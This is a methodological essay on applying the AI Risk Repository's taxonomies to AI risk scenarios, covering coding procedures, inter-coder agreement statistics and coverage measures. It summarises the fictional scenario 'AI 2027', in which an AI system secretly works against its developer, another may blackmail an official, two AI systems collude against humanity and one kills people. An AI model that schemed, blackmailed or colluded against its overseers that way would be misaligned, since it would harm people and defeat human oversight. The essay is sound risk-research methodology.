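Three more subdomains are only mentioned or raised as possibilities. The scenario refers to a chatbot that once told a user to die (1.2), suggests that Agent-5 may blackmail an official (4.3), and describes a staged test in which an activist for AI rights offers to free Agent-3 (7.5). No passage clearly fits the remaining four subdomains, which are unfair discrimination (1.1), unequal performance (1.3), privacy (2.1) and the loss of a shared reality (3.2). A very literal coder could argue for privacy, because robots scan the brains of the dead without anyone's consent.

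The checklist needs a threshold because a single sentence can be enough for a "yes". Only three of the repository's 74 documents cover more than 17 subdomains, and half cover eight or fewer. The scenario's count is high by comparison, but several of its subdomains don't affect how the story ends, and counting only those that do would probably leave about ten. The scenario's count is also hard to compare with the documents' counts because theirs follow the single-code rule.

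The checklist works well for finding absent risks and combinations of risks. For example, a reader can use its columns to count how many scenarios about weapons also include a governance failure. The event table would be a poor source for this count because it has no row for weapons built by people (4.2) or governance failure (6.5).

The three procedures preserve different parts of the same story.

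| Fact in the story | Whole story | Event by event | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system deliberately kills people | Kept | Kept | Only the conflict of goals |
| OpenBrain did not choose Agent-4's aims | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| A committee could have stopped using Agent-4 | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Competition continues for years | Lost | Recorded once | Kept, without its duration |
| Nobody can read Agent-4's reasoning | Lost | Lost | Kept |
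| Young people befriend AI systems | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| The vote makes Agent-5 possible | Lost | Only the order | Lost |

### The narrator and the characters

Characters in a scenario may disagree about what is happening, which seldom happens with a one-line risk. At the committee meeting in *AI 2027*, worried researchers argue that Agent-4 may be working against the company, while other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The narrator later confirms the worried researchers' concern: "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." A coder who relied on the executives would have no reason to enter 7.1.

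The peace agreement of 2029 is an even better test. The people in the story believe it ends an arms race and makes AI serve everyone, but the narrator describes it as a bargain between two AI systems whose interests are both opposed to those of humans. If a journalist living in 2029 had narrated the same events, the coder would have seen a diplomatic success instead of the multi-agent risks in the table above.

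*AI 2027* has boxes beside the story that explain how Agent-4's goals develop, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present much of this as their best guess. These boxes make intent easier to code, but few scenarios include them. In a collection that also contained ordinary short stories, *AI 2027* could therefore receive more "Intentional" codes partly because it explains more.

### One scenario or two

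*AI 2027* has a second ending, the "slowdown", which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote after the race ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. It starts from the same branching point, with the same misaligned system and the same worries about concentrated power, but humans remain in control.

The whole-story procedure must treat each ending as a separate scenario. A single row could cover both human extinction and continued human control only by using "Other". A combined checklist could also make two subdomains appear to occur together when each belongs to a different future.

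The choice is less obvious with the event procedure. The first three events in the table come before the branching point, so they belong to both endings. A researcher who treats the endings as two complete scenarios will count the theft of Agent-2 twice, but one who combines them will have a list containing decisions that could not both have happened.

The best way to count depends on the question. To compare possible futures, a researcher should count each ending as a scenario but mark the shared events and include them only once in any total. To find out how many writers have thought of a particular danger, it makes more sense to count *AI 2027* as one work. The two counts could differ greatly in a collection that includes continuations by other people, because *AI 2027* invited readers to continue the story from wherever they disagreed, with prizes planned for the best alternatives. Ten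 continuations that keep the scene in which spies steal an AI model would not be ten independent predictions of that theft.

### Stories without a culprit

*AI 2027* is relatively easy to code because it has a villain. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to society as a whole, observes that most research papers on such risks focus on the misalignment of a single advanced AI system. It accepts that misalignment is a problem but argues that large-scale harm, even human extinction, can have other causes too.

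The repository places this paper's risks under only four subdomains: weapons and mass harm (4.2), competitive dynamics (6.4), governance failure (6.5) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3). In their supplement, Slattery and colleagues cite the paper on terrorism, on profit-seeking developers whose products cause harms such as pollution or mental illness, and on products that turn out to be addictive because their designers left out safeguards.

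The paper's coded risks all have either "Human" or "AI" as their causal entity, whereas 58 of the 74 documents contain at least one risk coded "Other". That is somewhat surprising for a paper that looks beyond single systems. The codes may still be correct for the individual entries, because a short description can emphasise one cause even when a longer story would show several.

An invented story of diffuse responsibility shows how this could happen. Supermarkets let AI agents order their food. Wholesalers, hauliers and mills then buy agents too, because human buyers can't negotiate fast enough. Each agent lowers its company's costs, as its owner intended. Over eight years, the agents stop buying from most small farms and let the country's grain stores run down, because storage costs money. The competition authority examines the companies one by one and finds nothing illegal. After two bad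 harvests, all the agents bid for the same few shipments of grain, the price rises tenfold, and people in poorer regions go hungry.

| Procedure | Codes for the food story |
|---|---|
| Whole story | Other, Unintentional, Post-deployment, 7.6 |
| Event 1: companies hand purchasing to AI agents | Human, Unintentional, Post-deployment, 5.2 |
| Event 2: the agents drop small farms and run down the grain stores | AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment, 7.6 |
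| Event 3: the authority clears each company | Human, Unintentional, Post-deployment, 6.5 |
| Event 4: the agents bid against each other | AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment, 7.6 |
| Checklist | 5.2, 6.2, 6.5, 7.6 |

Only the row for the whole story has "Other" as its entity. Each event has a clear actor, so the event table contains two human causes, two AI causes and no shared ones. By splitting the story, the coder has lost its most distinctive feature, that none of these acts would have caused the hunger alone. Dividing a broad danger into short entries could have the same effect in the repository, though the published codes for *TASRA* are not enough to show that it did.

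So the whole-story procedure works better here than it did with *AI 2027*, and the event procedure works worse. The first event is also hard to treat as a single event, because it consists of thousands of small decisions over several years.

The companies in the food story buy agents to keep up with each other, but subdomain 6.4, competitive dynamics, is for races between AI developers or states, so 5.2 fits them better. Of the four subdomains in the checklist, only governance failure is among the four that the repository uses for Critch and Russell's paper, *TASRA*. The overlap is small partly because *TASRA* was in the first version of the repository, which had no subdomain for multi-agent risks. The food story is not Critch and Russell's, so the difference is not evidence that the repository's team miscoded their paper. It does suggest that researchers should code a story directly, even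 if the repository already has codes for the paper it appears in.

### Rules for a scenario codebook

A codebook for scenarios could keep the repository's definitions and add rules for what they do not cover. These ten rules are proposals, and coders should test them on a few scenarios before using them on a full set.

1. Treat each consistent course of events as one scenario. If a work branches, code each ending separately and mark the events that the endings share.
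2. Include an event only if the ending would be hard to explain without it. In *AI 2027*, this rule excludes the American cyberattacks, which do little damage, but includes the refusal to pause the race. The table of eight events should therefore strictly have nine.
3. Start a new event when a different entity acts or a different harm occurs. A new date or place is not enough. The theft of Agent-2 involves an insider and about 25 servers, but it is one event.
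4. Treat a gradual change as one event with a start date and an end date, and note whether any single decision brought it about.
5. Agree on the list of events before anyone assigns codes. Otherwise, coders who disagree about a code may actually be coding different events.
6. Follow the narrator when the narrator and the characters disagree. If the narrator is silent and the characters disagree, enter "Other" and note that the cause or intent is unspecified.
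7. Infer causes and motives only from what the text shows people and systems doing, and mark these codes as inferred. Use notes and explanatory boxes when the story leaves a motive open, but do not use outside knowledge about real companies or AI systems.
8. Give each event one level per causal factor and no more than two subdomains, with the more important one first. Allow the second when the text shows both a hazard and the harm it leads to, or gives two conditions that explain the event. The committee's vote could then be 6.4 and 6.5, because its members feared losing the race and were also too weak a check on the company.
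9. Allow any number of subdomains in the checklist, but record a passage for each. Keep things that happen separate from things that characters only fear or mention.
10. Work out the codes for the whole story last, from the event that directly causes the worst harm. If no single entity's act would have caused that harm, enter "Other" for the entity and list the entities involved. Under this rule, *AI 2027* is coded as "AI" because Consensus-1 could kill people without further help, while the food story remains "Other".

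## How far coders agree

A codebook for scenarios is useful only if different people give the same story much the same codes. The repository gives little evidence that they would. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks with their taxonomies. They recommend such a study, with coders from outside their own team.

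The AI Risk Repository paper reports two high agreement figures, 91% and 100%, but both measure agreement on which documents to include in the review, not on how to code risks. Two screeners judged the same 23 articles and agreed on 21 (91%). In a later check on a tenth of the full texts, they agreed every time. Deciding whether to include an article is a yes-or-no choice, which is probably much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

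The codes themselves have no agreement figure, because only one reviewer coded each risk. Discussing doubtful cases with the team can make a database more consistent, but it won't catch cases where the reviewer felt confident and a colleague would have chosen a different code.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of units to which two coders give the same code. This share can be misleading when one code is very common. Two people who entered "Post-deployment" for almost everything would agree most of the time without reading the stories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

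kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each coder assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders give timing codes to 50 events and agree on 40 of them, so p_o is 0.80. Each uses the codes in the repository's proportions, which are 62% post-deployment, 25% "Other" and 13% pre-deployment. The probability that both enter "Post-deployment" by chance is 0.62 × 0.62, or 0.384. Adding 0.25 × 0.25 and 0.13 × 0.13 gives a p_e of 0.464. Kappa is then 0.336 / 0.536, or about 0.63. In other words, chance would produce about 23 matches, and the coders agreed on about 17 of the other 27 events.

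The same 80% agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on how evenly the coders use the codes.

| Code and proportions | Agreement by chance | Kappa if coders agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, as in the repository (35/35/30) | 34% | 0.70 |
| Entity, as in the repository (42/38/20) | 36% | 0.69 |
| Timing, as in the repository (62/25/13) | 46% | 0.63 |
| Entity, as in the AI Incident Database (71/28/1) | 58% | 0.52 |
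| Timing, in an invented set of stories (90/6/4) | 82% | −0.08 |

In the last row, each coder enters "Post-deployment" for 45 of 50 stories, but the two never agree on an exception. Kappa is therefore slightly negative, even though most of their codes match. This could easily happen in a collection where nearly every disaster follows a product's release, so researchers should publish the raw agreement beside kappa.

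Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In the example with 50 events, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.42 to 0.83. That range extends from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many researchers still use.

### Several codes for one event

This form of kappa assumes that each coder gives each unit exactly one code, but the codebook proposed for scenarios allows two subdomains per event and any number in the checklist. If one coder gave the committee's vote in *AI 2027* the codes 6.4 (competitive dynamics) and 6.5 (governance failure), and another entered only 6.4, kappa would count this as total disagreement, just as if the second coder had entered toxic content.

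Jaccard similarity gives partial credit by dividing the number of codes that two coders share by the number of distinct codes that either of them used, which gives 1/2 for the committee's vote. A mean of 0.5 over many events is harder to interpret. The coders might share half of the codes on every event, as they do here, or they might match exactly on half of the events and share no codes on the rest. The mean also depends on how the researcher treats events that neither coder coded, since counting them as perfect matches raises it.

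Krippendorff's alpha combines partial credit with a correction for chance:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between the sets of codes that different coders gave the same unit. D_e is the average distance between sets drawn from the whole pool, regardless of unit. The distance can be 1 minus the Jaccard similarity. If sets for the same unit differ by 0.30 on average, and sets drawn from the whole pool differ by 0.85, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.85, or about 0.65. The measure also works with more than two coders and with missing codes, both of which are likely in a project that takes months.

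### Company reports and the 24 subdomains

The most useful evidence on the subdomains comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. The study used a language model, GPT-5.2, to code whether each passage from the companies' documents acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of the 24 subdomains applied. A passage could have several. Human reviewers then independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.

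| Question | Measure | Model with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Which of the 24 subdomains apply? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

The ranges cover different pairs of coders. Two coders' subdomain codes overlapped by about a half to two-thirds. That is far more than chance would produce with 24 categories, unless a few of them dominated, but one coder's choices still don't reliably predict another's. For their results, Saeri and colleagues had a human reviewer go through all the evidence for each company and risk and decide whether the company had acknowledged it, rather than relying on the raw labels.

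One example passage shows how such differences arise. In a 2024 document, Intel warns that AI models may amplify biases, and that people can manipulate language models to "generate or spread misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The model gave the passage two codes, 1.1 for discrimination and 4.3 for fraud. A second coder could reasonably add 4.1 because the misinformation is deliberate, which would reduce the similarity to the model's codes to 2/3. A third could reasonably add both 4.1 and 2.2, the latter because someone is manipulating an AI system, which would reduce the similarity to 1/2.

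Saeri and colleagues describe the subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive", while Slattery and colleagues, who include several of the same people, accept that they overlap. This difference affects how to interpret a low agreement score. If the subdomains are mutually exclusive, at least one coder must be wrong when two coders disagree about a risk, and better training should reduce the errors. Both coders may be right if the subdomains overlap, and training would mainly teach them to make the same arbitrary choice. The second view is more convincing because the published definitions overlap.

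Allowing several codes, as *Unmitigated?* did, removes some of the arbitrary choices. It also adds a source of disagreement, because one coder may enter only the obvious code while another enters every code that could apply.

*Unmitigated?* found that people and models recognise a risk more easily than they categorise it, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model. That study tested the model on 474 mentions of AI in company reports, using a different scheme of ten risk categories. The model identified 97% of the mentions that described a risk, and 82% of the mentions it labelled as risks did describe one. Its mean Jaccard similarity to the reference labels was 0.73 for the type of mention and 0.33 for the category of risk. One annotator produced the reference labels, and every disagreement with the model was then reviewed, so the labels don't show how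 far two people would have agreed.

### Incidents, model cards and use cases

Several other projects have used language models to help apply the repository's taxonomies. Their published figures often measure something other than agreement on the codes, so they are easy to misread.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how incidents in the AI Incident Database get their causal and domain codes. In a single request for each incident, Claude Sonnet summarises the news reports, lists the harms and assigns the codes. A separate request produces a severity rating for the harm. From spot-checks, Mylius estimates that about 20% of incidents have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

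The checks on severity did not test the other codes, so they do not show that those codes are 80% accurate. The near absence of "Other" from the database's entity and intent codes therefore remains unexplained. The tool stores a short reason for each decision, so readers can check individual cases. Mylius advises treating patterns in the data as illustrative until a further study has validated them.

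*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real test. The researchers collected risks from model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their AI models, and compared them with the repository and with reported incidents. GPT-4o classified each model-card risk and each incident three times, and they kept only the categories that appeared at least twice.

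Having a model code each text several times and taking the majority answer removes some random variation. If the model chose the right category 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of three answers would be right about 90% of the time. But if the model misunderstands a text, it will probably make the same mistake each time, and the majority answer will also be wrong.

Rao and colleagues checked the results in three ways, with rather different outcomes.

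| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o against human codes for 50 model-card risks | 84% agreement |
| GPT-4o against the repository's human codes, for the seven domains | 83% accuracy |
| Human review of the categories already assigned to the whole catalog | Under 1% judged wrong |

The domain test is encouraging, but choosing among seven domains is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains. The test also covered only 50 risks, so the 84% figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction.

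The third figure is much better than the other two because the reviewers had an easier task. They only had to decide whether an existing code was acceptable, not choose one independently, and a risk that fits several domains has several acceptable codes. Rao and colleagues saw this when they examined the mismatches with the repository. For example, GPT-4o placed a risk about systems used for purposes their creators did not intend under malicious misuse, while the repository places it under AI system safety. They concluded that many such mismatches were not necessarily errors.

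*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tests another skill, judging whether a given risk is relevant to a given use of AI. Its system searches the web for evidence. The test set had 200 uses derived from reported incidents, each paired with the risk recorded for it, and 120 invented pairs, five for each of the 24 subdomains, in which the risk was meant to be irrelevant. The system scored 0.91 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of relevant risks it finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.77.

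*LITMUS* appears to use labels from the AI Incident Database as the correct answers for the incidents. If these are the automated codes that Mylius describes, the test partly measures whether one model's codes match another's. The system also did not have to choose a subdomain, because the researchers supplied one each time and asked whether it applied.

That yes-or-no format resembles the checklist for scenarios, and wording affected its results. When Tirupathi and colleagues changed the claim from "is a risk" to "is not a risk", the system's false alarms fell from 33 to 11, but the relevant risks it missed rose from 4 to 23. The F1 score stayed at 0.91. False alarms from GPT-OSS-120B, a language model without the search system, rose from 32 to 55, almost half of the 120 irrelevant pairs. Someone who asks a model 24 such questions about each story may therefore get more or fewer risks checked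 depending on the phrasing.

Three experts also reviewed 50 of the system's records and rated whether its reasoning and evidence were sound, answering "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". They did not judge which subdomain applied. On average, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, without correction for chance. If each expert had answered "correct" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two options, 72% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.18.

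### Laws and policies

According to CSET, the team mapping AI governance documents to the repository's subdomains first tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that the team used this pilot to assess how far the reviewers and models agreed and what each approach cost.

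With six documents, each reviewer makes 144 decisions about whether a subdomain is present. Many are probably easy, because most laws clearly don't concern AI welfare, for example. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reports that a systematic validation study is still in progress, with spot-checks in the meantime.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the classifications tend to overstate coverage when a text contains language about governance. This bias could partly explain why governance failure (6.5) was among the most covered subdomains in CSET's early results. A model might make the same mistake with stories, coding 6.5 whenever a minister or regulator appears.

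The project has a rule against this error that would also suit scenarios. Hung and colleagues explain that a document describing a system of oversight counts under 6.5 only if it also describes how that oversight might fail. In a scenario, a regulator who inspects a product and orders a recall would therefore not count as a governance failure.

### When people disagree, models can't agree with everyone

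Disagreement among human coders limits how closely a model can agree with them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find reported incidents in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. If a chatbot gave a distressed user a helpline number and then carried on discussing methods, one reviewer might decide that it failed to discourage the user and another that it made an adequate attempt, so the model's answer could match only one of theirs.

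If two reviewers agree on 70 of 100 incidents, a model can match both on those 70 but at most one of them on each of the other 30. Its average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 85%. In general, the limit is (1 + p) / 2, where p is the proportion of incidents on which the reviewers agree.

The same formula works for mean Jaccard similarity. In *Unmitigated?*, the two people whose labels were least alike had a mean similarity of 0.48 on the subdomains, so no set of labels for the same passages could average more than 0.74 with the two of them. A scenario researcher whose model scores 0.70 should therefore find out how well people score before trying to improve the model.

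The formula also shows how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as happened in *Unmitigated?*. A model whose labels fall between those of two coders will be closer to each of them than they are to each other. This makes it a good stand-in for a typical coder, which may be all a large project needs. But its codes aren't necessarily more accurate than people's, because the coders may all share a misunderstanding.

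### From reports to stories

| Study | Material | What it found about agreement on the repository's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Passages from company documents | Mean similarity of 0.48–0.64 between people and 0.51–0.76 between model and human, for 24 subdomains |
| Rao and colleagues | Model cards and repository entries | 83% accuracy against the repository's codes, for seven domains |
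| Tirupathi and colleagues | Uses of AI based on incidents, and invented pairs | F1 of 0.91 on whether a given subdomain applies |
| Mylius | News reports of incidents | No figure for the causal or domain codes |
| CSET | Laws and policies | Pilot with six documents, followed by a validation study still in progress |

None of these studies reports how far people agree on entity, intent or timing, the three variables in the Causal Taxonomy. That taxonomy is the part of the scheme most like a description of a plot, but it has the least evidence on agreement.

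Coders will probably agree less on the domain codes for stories than they did for company documents. Saeri and colleagues found their passages with 165 search terms, many of which came from the taxonomy itself, such as "algorithmic bias", "deepfake" and "prompt injection", so the coder often had a strong hint. A story is more likely to describe a woman whose bank rejects her loan application and cannot explain why. The coder must then decide whether this is discrimination (1.1), an opaque system (7.4) or an ordinary error (7.3).

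The companies also wrote about different risks from those that dominate scenarios of advanced AI. Five subdomains, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, accounted for over half of the acknowledgements. Almost no company acknowledged power centralization, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether people agree on these three codes, which coders are likely to need for a scenario about an AI race.

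Coders will probably also agree less on longer texts. The extracts in *Unmitigated?* were typically a few paragraphs long, so two coders who disagreed had still read the same short passage. In a forty-page scenario, they may base their codes on different chapters. Agreeing on a list of events beforehand would prevent much of this problem in the event procedure, but not in codes for the whole story, because coders must still decide which event matters most.

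Entity and timing should be easier to code in stories than in lists of risks, because stories, like incident reports, describe particular events. But without an agreement figure for the incident codes, there is no way to tell how much easier.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a partly comparable study, used short hypothetical cases to examine what Australian universities' rules on generative AI permit. A second human coder agreed with 43 of 75 overall classifications, a kappa of 0.395 for five categories. On a narrower question about disclosure, agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.824. Agreement can evidently vary widely between questions, even with the same coders and material.

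Of the 32 disagreements, half were between "Clearly prohibited" and "Potential policy breach", and 14 involved "Indeterminate". If coders of scenarios behave similarly, they will often disagree about whether to enter "Other" or choose "AI" or "Human". They would be disagreeing about where to set the threshold for choosing, and written examples might help more with that than longer definitions.

### A study of scenario coding

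A study of about thirty scenarios and 300 events could answer most of the open questions. Six coders from outside the MIT team would work in two groups of three. One group would use only the repository's published definitions, and the other would also use the rules proposed for scenarios. If coders in the second group agreed with each other more than those in the first, that would show the rules are useful, and if they didn't, a simpler codebook would be enough.

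The scenarios should include detailed forecasts, short fiction and stories of diffuse accidents with no villain. The researchers should also write some new ones, because language models may have been trained on *AI 2027* and discussions of it, and could therefore code it from memory instead of from the text. New scenarios can also provide enough examples of rare subdomains. *The AI Risk Observatory*'s test set contained no genuine cases of harm, so all 40 passages that the model labelled as harm were false alarms, and the set couldn't show whether the model would recognise a real case. To avoid this problem, each subdomain should occur in at least five scenarios.

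The coders would first separately split ten of the thirty scenarios into events, to measure how far they agree on what the events are. They would then each code the same agreed list of events for all thirty scenarios, without discussing the coding until everyone had finished. The researchers should keep these first codes even if the coders later settle their differences, because agreement after discussion shows only that people can compromise.

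With 300 events and 80% agreement on timing, the confidence interval for kappa would narrow to about 0.54–0.71. Events from the same story resemble each other, so the true interval would be somewhat wider, and the researchers should calculate it by resampling whole scenarios. Measuring agreement on whole-story codes would require more scenarios, since thirty scenarios provide only thirty such codes. Adding a hundred very short stories would be practical.

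The results should include a separate agreement figure for each causal code, alpha for the sets of subdomains, and a table of the codes most often confused. Coders will probably most often confuse 5.2 with 7.1 in stories about losing control, and 7.1 with 7.2 in stories about powerful systems. A language model could code the same events three times, with both positive and negative wording for the checklist, and the researchers would compare its codes with each person's separately.

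Krippendorff usually advises relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. The results for human coders in *Unmitigated?* suggest that the 24 subdomains might not reach 0.667 for stories, although a mean Jaccard similarity and an alpha are not directly comparable. If the subdomains fall short, researchers could publish results for the seven domains, which are coarser but easier to agree on. Where coders confuse two subdomains from different domains, such as 5.2 and 7.1, merging the two may be better, because reporting by domain would leave that confusion in the results.

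## Measuring coverage and gaps in a coded set of scenarios

The full map of possible futures has too many cells to be readable, even when coders agree on the codes. The three causal factors have three levels each, which gives 27 combinations, and crossing these with the 24 subdomains gives 648 cells. Twenty scenarios with one set of codes each can fill at most 20 cells, so about 97% of the map would stay empty however different the scenarios were.

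The much larger AI Risk Repository, with roughly 1,500 coded risks, has the same problem. Slattery and colleagues publish a coarser table that combines entity and intent with the subdomains but leaves out timing, and 49 of its 216 cells are blank.

### Smaller maps

The simplest remedy is to count each factor separately. This gives nine causal levels and 24 subdomains, and twenty scenarios can fill many of these 33 categories. But separate counts miss combinations. Suppose ten scenarios are about criminals who use AI and ten are about AI systems that fail by accident. "Human", "AI", "Intentional" and "Unintentional" each have ten scenarios, yet the set has none in which an AI system does harm deliberately or a person does it by mistake. A table of entity against intent needs only nine cells and would show both gaps.

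Another option is to merge categories. Without "Other", the causal factors give eight types, as in Zhang and colleagues' incident dataset, and crossing these with the seven domains gives 56 cells. Twenty scenarios could fill at most 36% of them. But scenarios with joint causes have no cell, so the researcher has to list them separately.

### Coverage, evenness and distance

Three measures describe different features of a coded set. One is coverage, the share of categories with at least one scenario.

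Shannon evenness measures how equally the codes are spread over the occupied categories:

E = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(S)

Here p_i is the share of all assigned codes that fall in category i, and S is the number of occupied categories. Evenness is 1 if every occupied category has the same number of codes and approaches 0 as one category's share approaches 1.

Jaccard distance measures how much the codes of two scenarios differ. It is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity used for coder agreement, so it is 0 if the codes are identical and 1 if the scenarios have none in common. Ecologists use the same measures to compare habitats, with species in place of subdomains.

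The table applies two coding rules to four invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Several codes allowed | One code only |
|---|---|---|
| A: A company in a race hands its planning to an AI system that works against it, and regulators act too late | 5.2, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1 | 7.1 |
| B: Terrorists design a weapon with an AI model that no law restricts | 4.2, 6.5 | 4.2 |
| C: The owners of one AI system replace most workers and keep the profits | 6.1, 6.2 | 6.1 |
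| D: Two states race to build an AI system, which hides its skills at hacking and then turns on them | 6.4, 7.1, 7.2 | 7.1 |

When several codes are allowed, A and D have five distinct codes in total and share two of them (6.4 and 7.1), so their distance is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

| Measure | Several codes allowed | One code only |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomains covered | 8 of 24 (33%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Shannon evenness | 0.97 | 0.95 |
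| Distance between A and D | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean distance over all six pairs | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The two columns give different findings for the same stories. A researcher who allowed one code per scenario would report that nobody had written about competition or weak regulation, although each occurs in two of the four stories. The same researcher might also discard D as a duplicate of A.

Evenness hardly changes because it ignores empty categories. Dividing by ln(24) instead of ln(S) would include them and give values of 0.64 and 0.33. But a set of four scenarios with one code each could not score above 0.44 on that version, or cover more than 17% of the subdomains, so it makes sense to publish the highest possible value beside the result.

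Jaccard distance has a different weakness. It treats all subdomains as equally unlike each other, so it counts conflicting goals (7.1) as no closer to dangerous capabilities (7.2) than to environmental harm (6.6). Repeating the calculation with the seven domains helps somewhat. Scenarios C and D have a distance of 1 by subdomain but only 0.5 by domain, because both involve domain 6.

Climate researchers can avoid this problem when they have numerical scores. Beath (2025) compares scenarios on seven dimensions, including economic feasibility, fairness between regions and the speed of social change, and uses cluster analysis to pick contrasting examples and find gaps in the literature. On a numerical scale, a gap has a size and a position between known scenarios. The repository's subdomains have no such order, so researchers can't use adjacent subdomains to guess what belongs in an empty one.

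### What each scenario adds

Coverage also shows how much a set would lose without a particular scenario. Scenario A has the most codes of the four invented stories, but removing it would empty only one subdomain (5.2), because B and D cover its other three. Removing C, which has two codes, would empty both 6.1 and 6.2.

The repository's source documents show the same effect. The median document covers eight subdomains, as many as the four invented scenarios together, and none covers all 24. According to Slattery and colleagues' document-by-document table, the broadest framework, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20, and adding G'sell's framework, which covers 18, raises the total to 22. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy of systemic risks also covers 18, and Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks covers only 13, but together they cover all 24. They share only seven subdomains,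 so their Jaccard distance is 0.71, compared with 0.27 for the Gipiškis and G'sell frameworks.

Research on environmental scenarios has found a similar tension. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) measured the diversity of six major sets. The sets did relatively well, but the results suggested a trade-off between covering more possible futures and avoiding redundant scenarios. An earlier study, *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg), found that the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios could have been more diverse.

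Published AI scenarios will probably overlap more than scenarios that one team designed as a set, because nobody chose the published ones to complement each other and a popular story can inspire many imitations.

### The repository as a baseline

A count of empty categories is more useful when compared with a baseline. The repository's own distribution could serve as one, and the table gives it for the 27 causal combinations.

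| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | Under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | AI | Under 2% | 2% | Under 2% |
| Pre-deployment | Other | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| Post-deployment | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Post-deployment | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Timing "Other" | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
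| Timing "Other" | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Timing "Other" | Other | Under 2% | 2% | 8% |

The largest cell, with 18% of the risks, is harm that people cause intentionally after deployment. If the three factors were unrelated, only about 8% would fall there (0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62), so counting each factor separately would not show how often these levels occur together. The next largest cell, with 14%, is harm that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment.

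Seven combinations each account for under 2% of the risks, and together they account for roughly 5%. Six of the seven are pre-deployment. Stories can still easily include these rare combinations. In the event codes for *AI 2027*, an AI system intentionally causes two of the eight events before deployment, which is one of the seven.

The subdomains have two baselines, the share of risks and the share of documents.

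| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 6% |
| 7.1 AI with conflicting goals | 49% | 7% |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
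| 6.1 Power centralization | 41% | 4% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
| 1.2 Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
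| 7.4 Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| 3.2 Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 1% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

A topic's share of the risks can be a poor guide to how many documents mention it. Toxic content makes up more of the risks than cyberattacks and weapons, but only about half as many documents mention it. Multi-agent risks and false information each make up about 3% of the risks, but multi-agent risks come from five documents and false information from more than a third of the collection.

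The share of risks is a suitable comparison for scenarios with one code each, since each risk also has one. For scenarios coded with a checklist, the share of documents is a closer comparison, because a document, like a story, can cover many subdomains. Neither matches exactly, because most frameworks are meant to list a range of dangers, while a scenario needs only those its plot requires.

### Gaps to expect by chance

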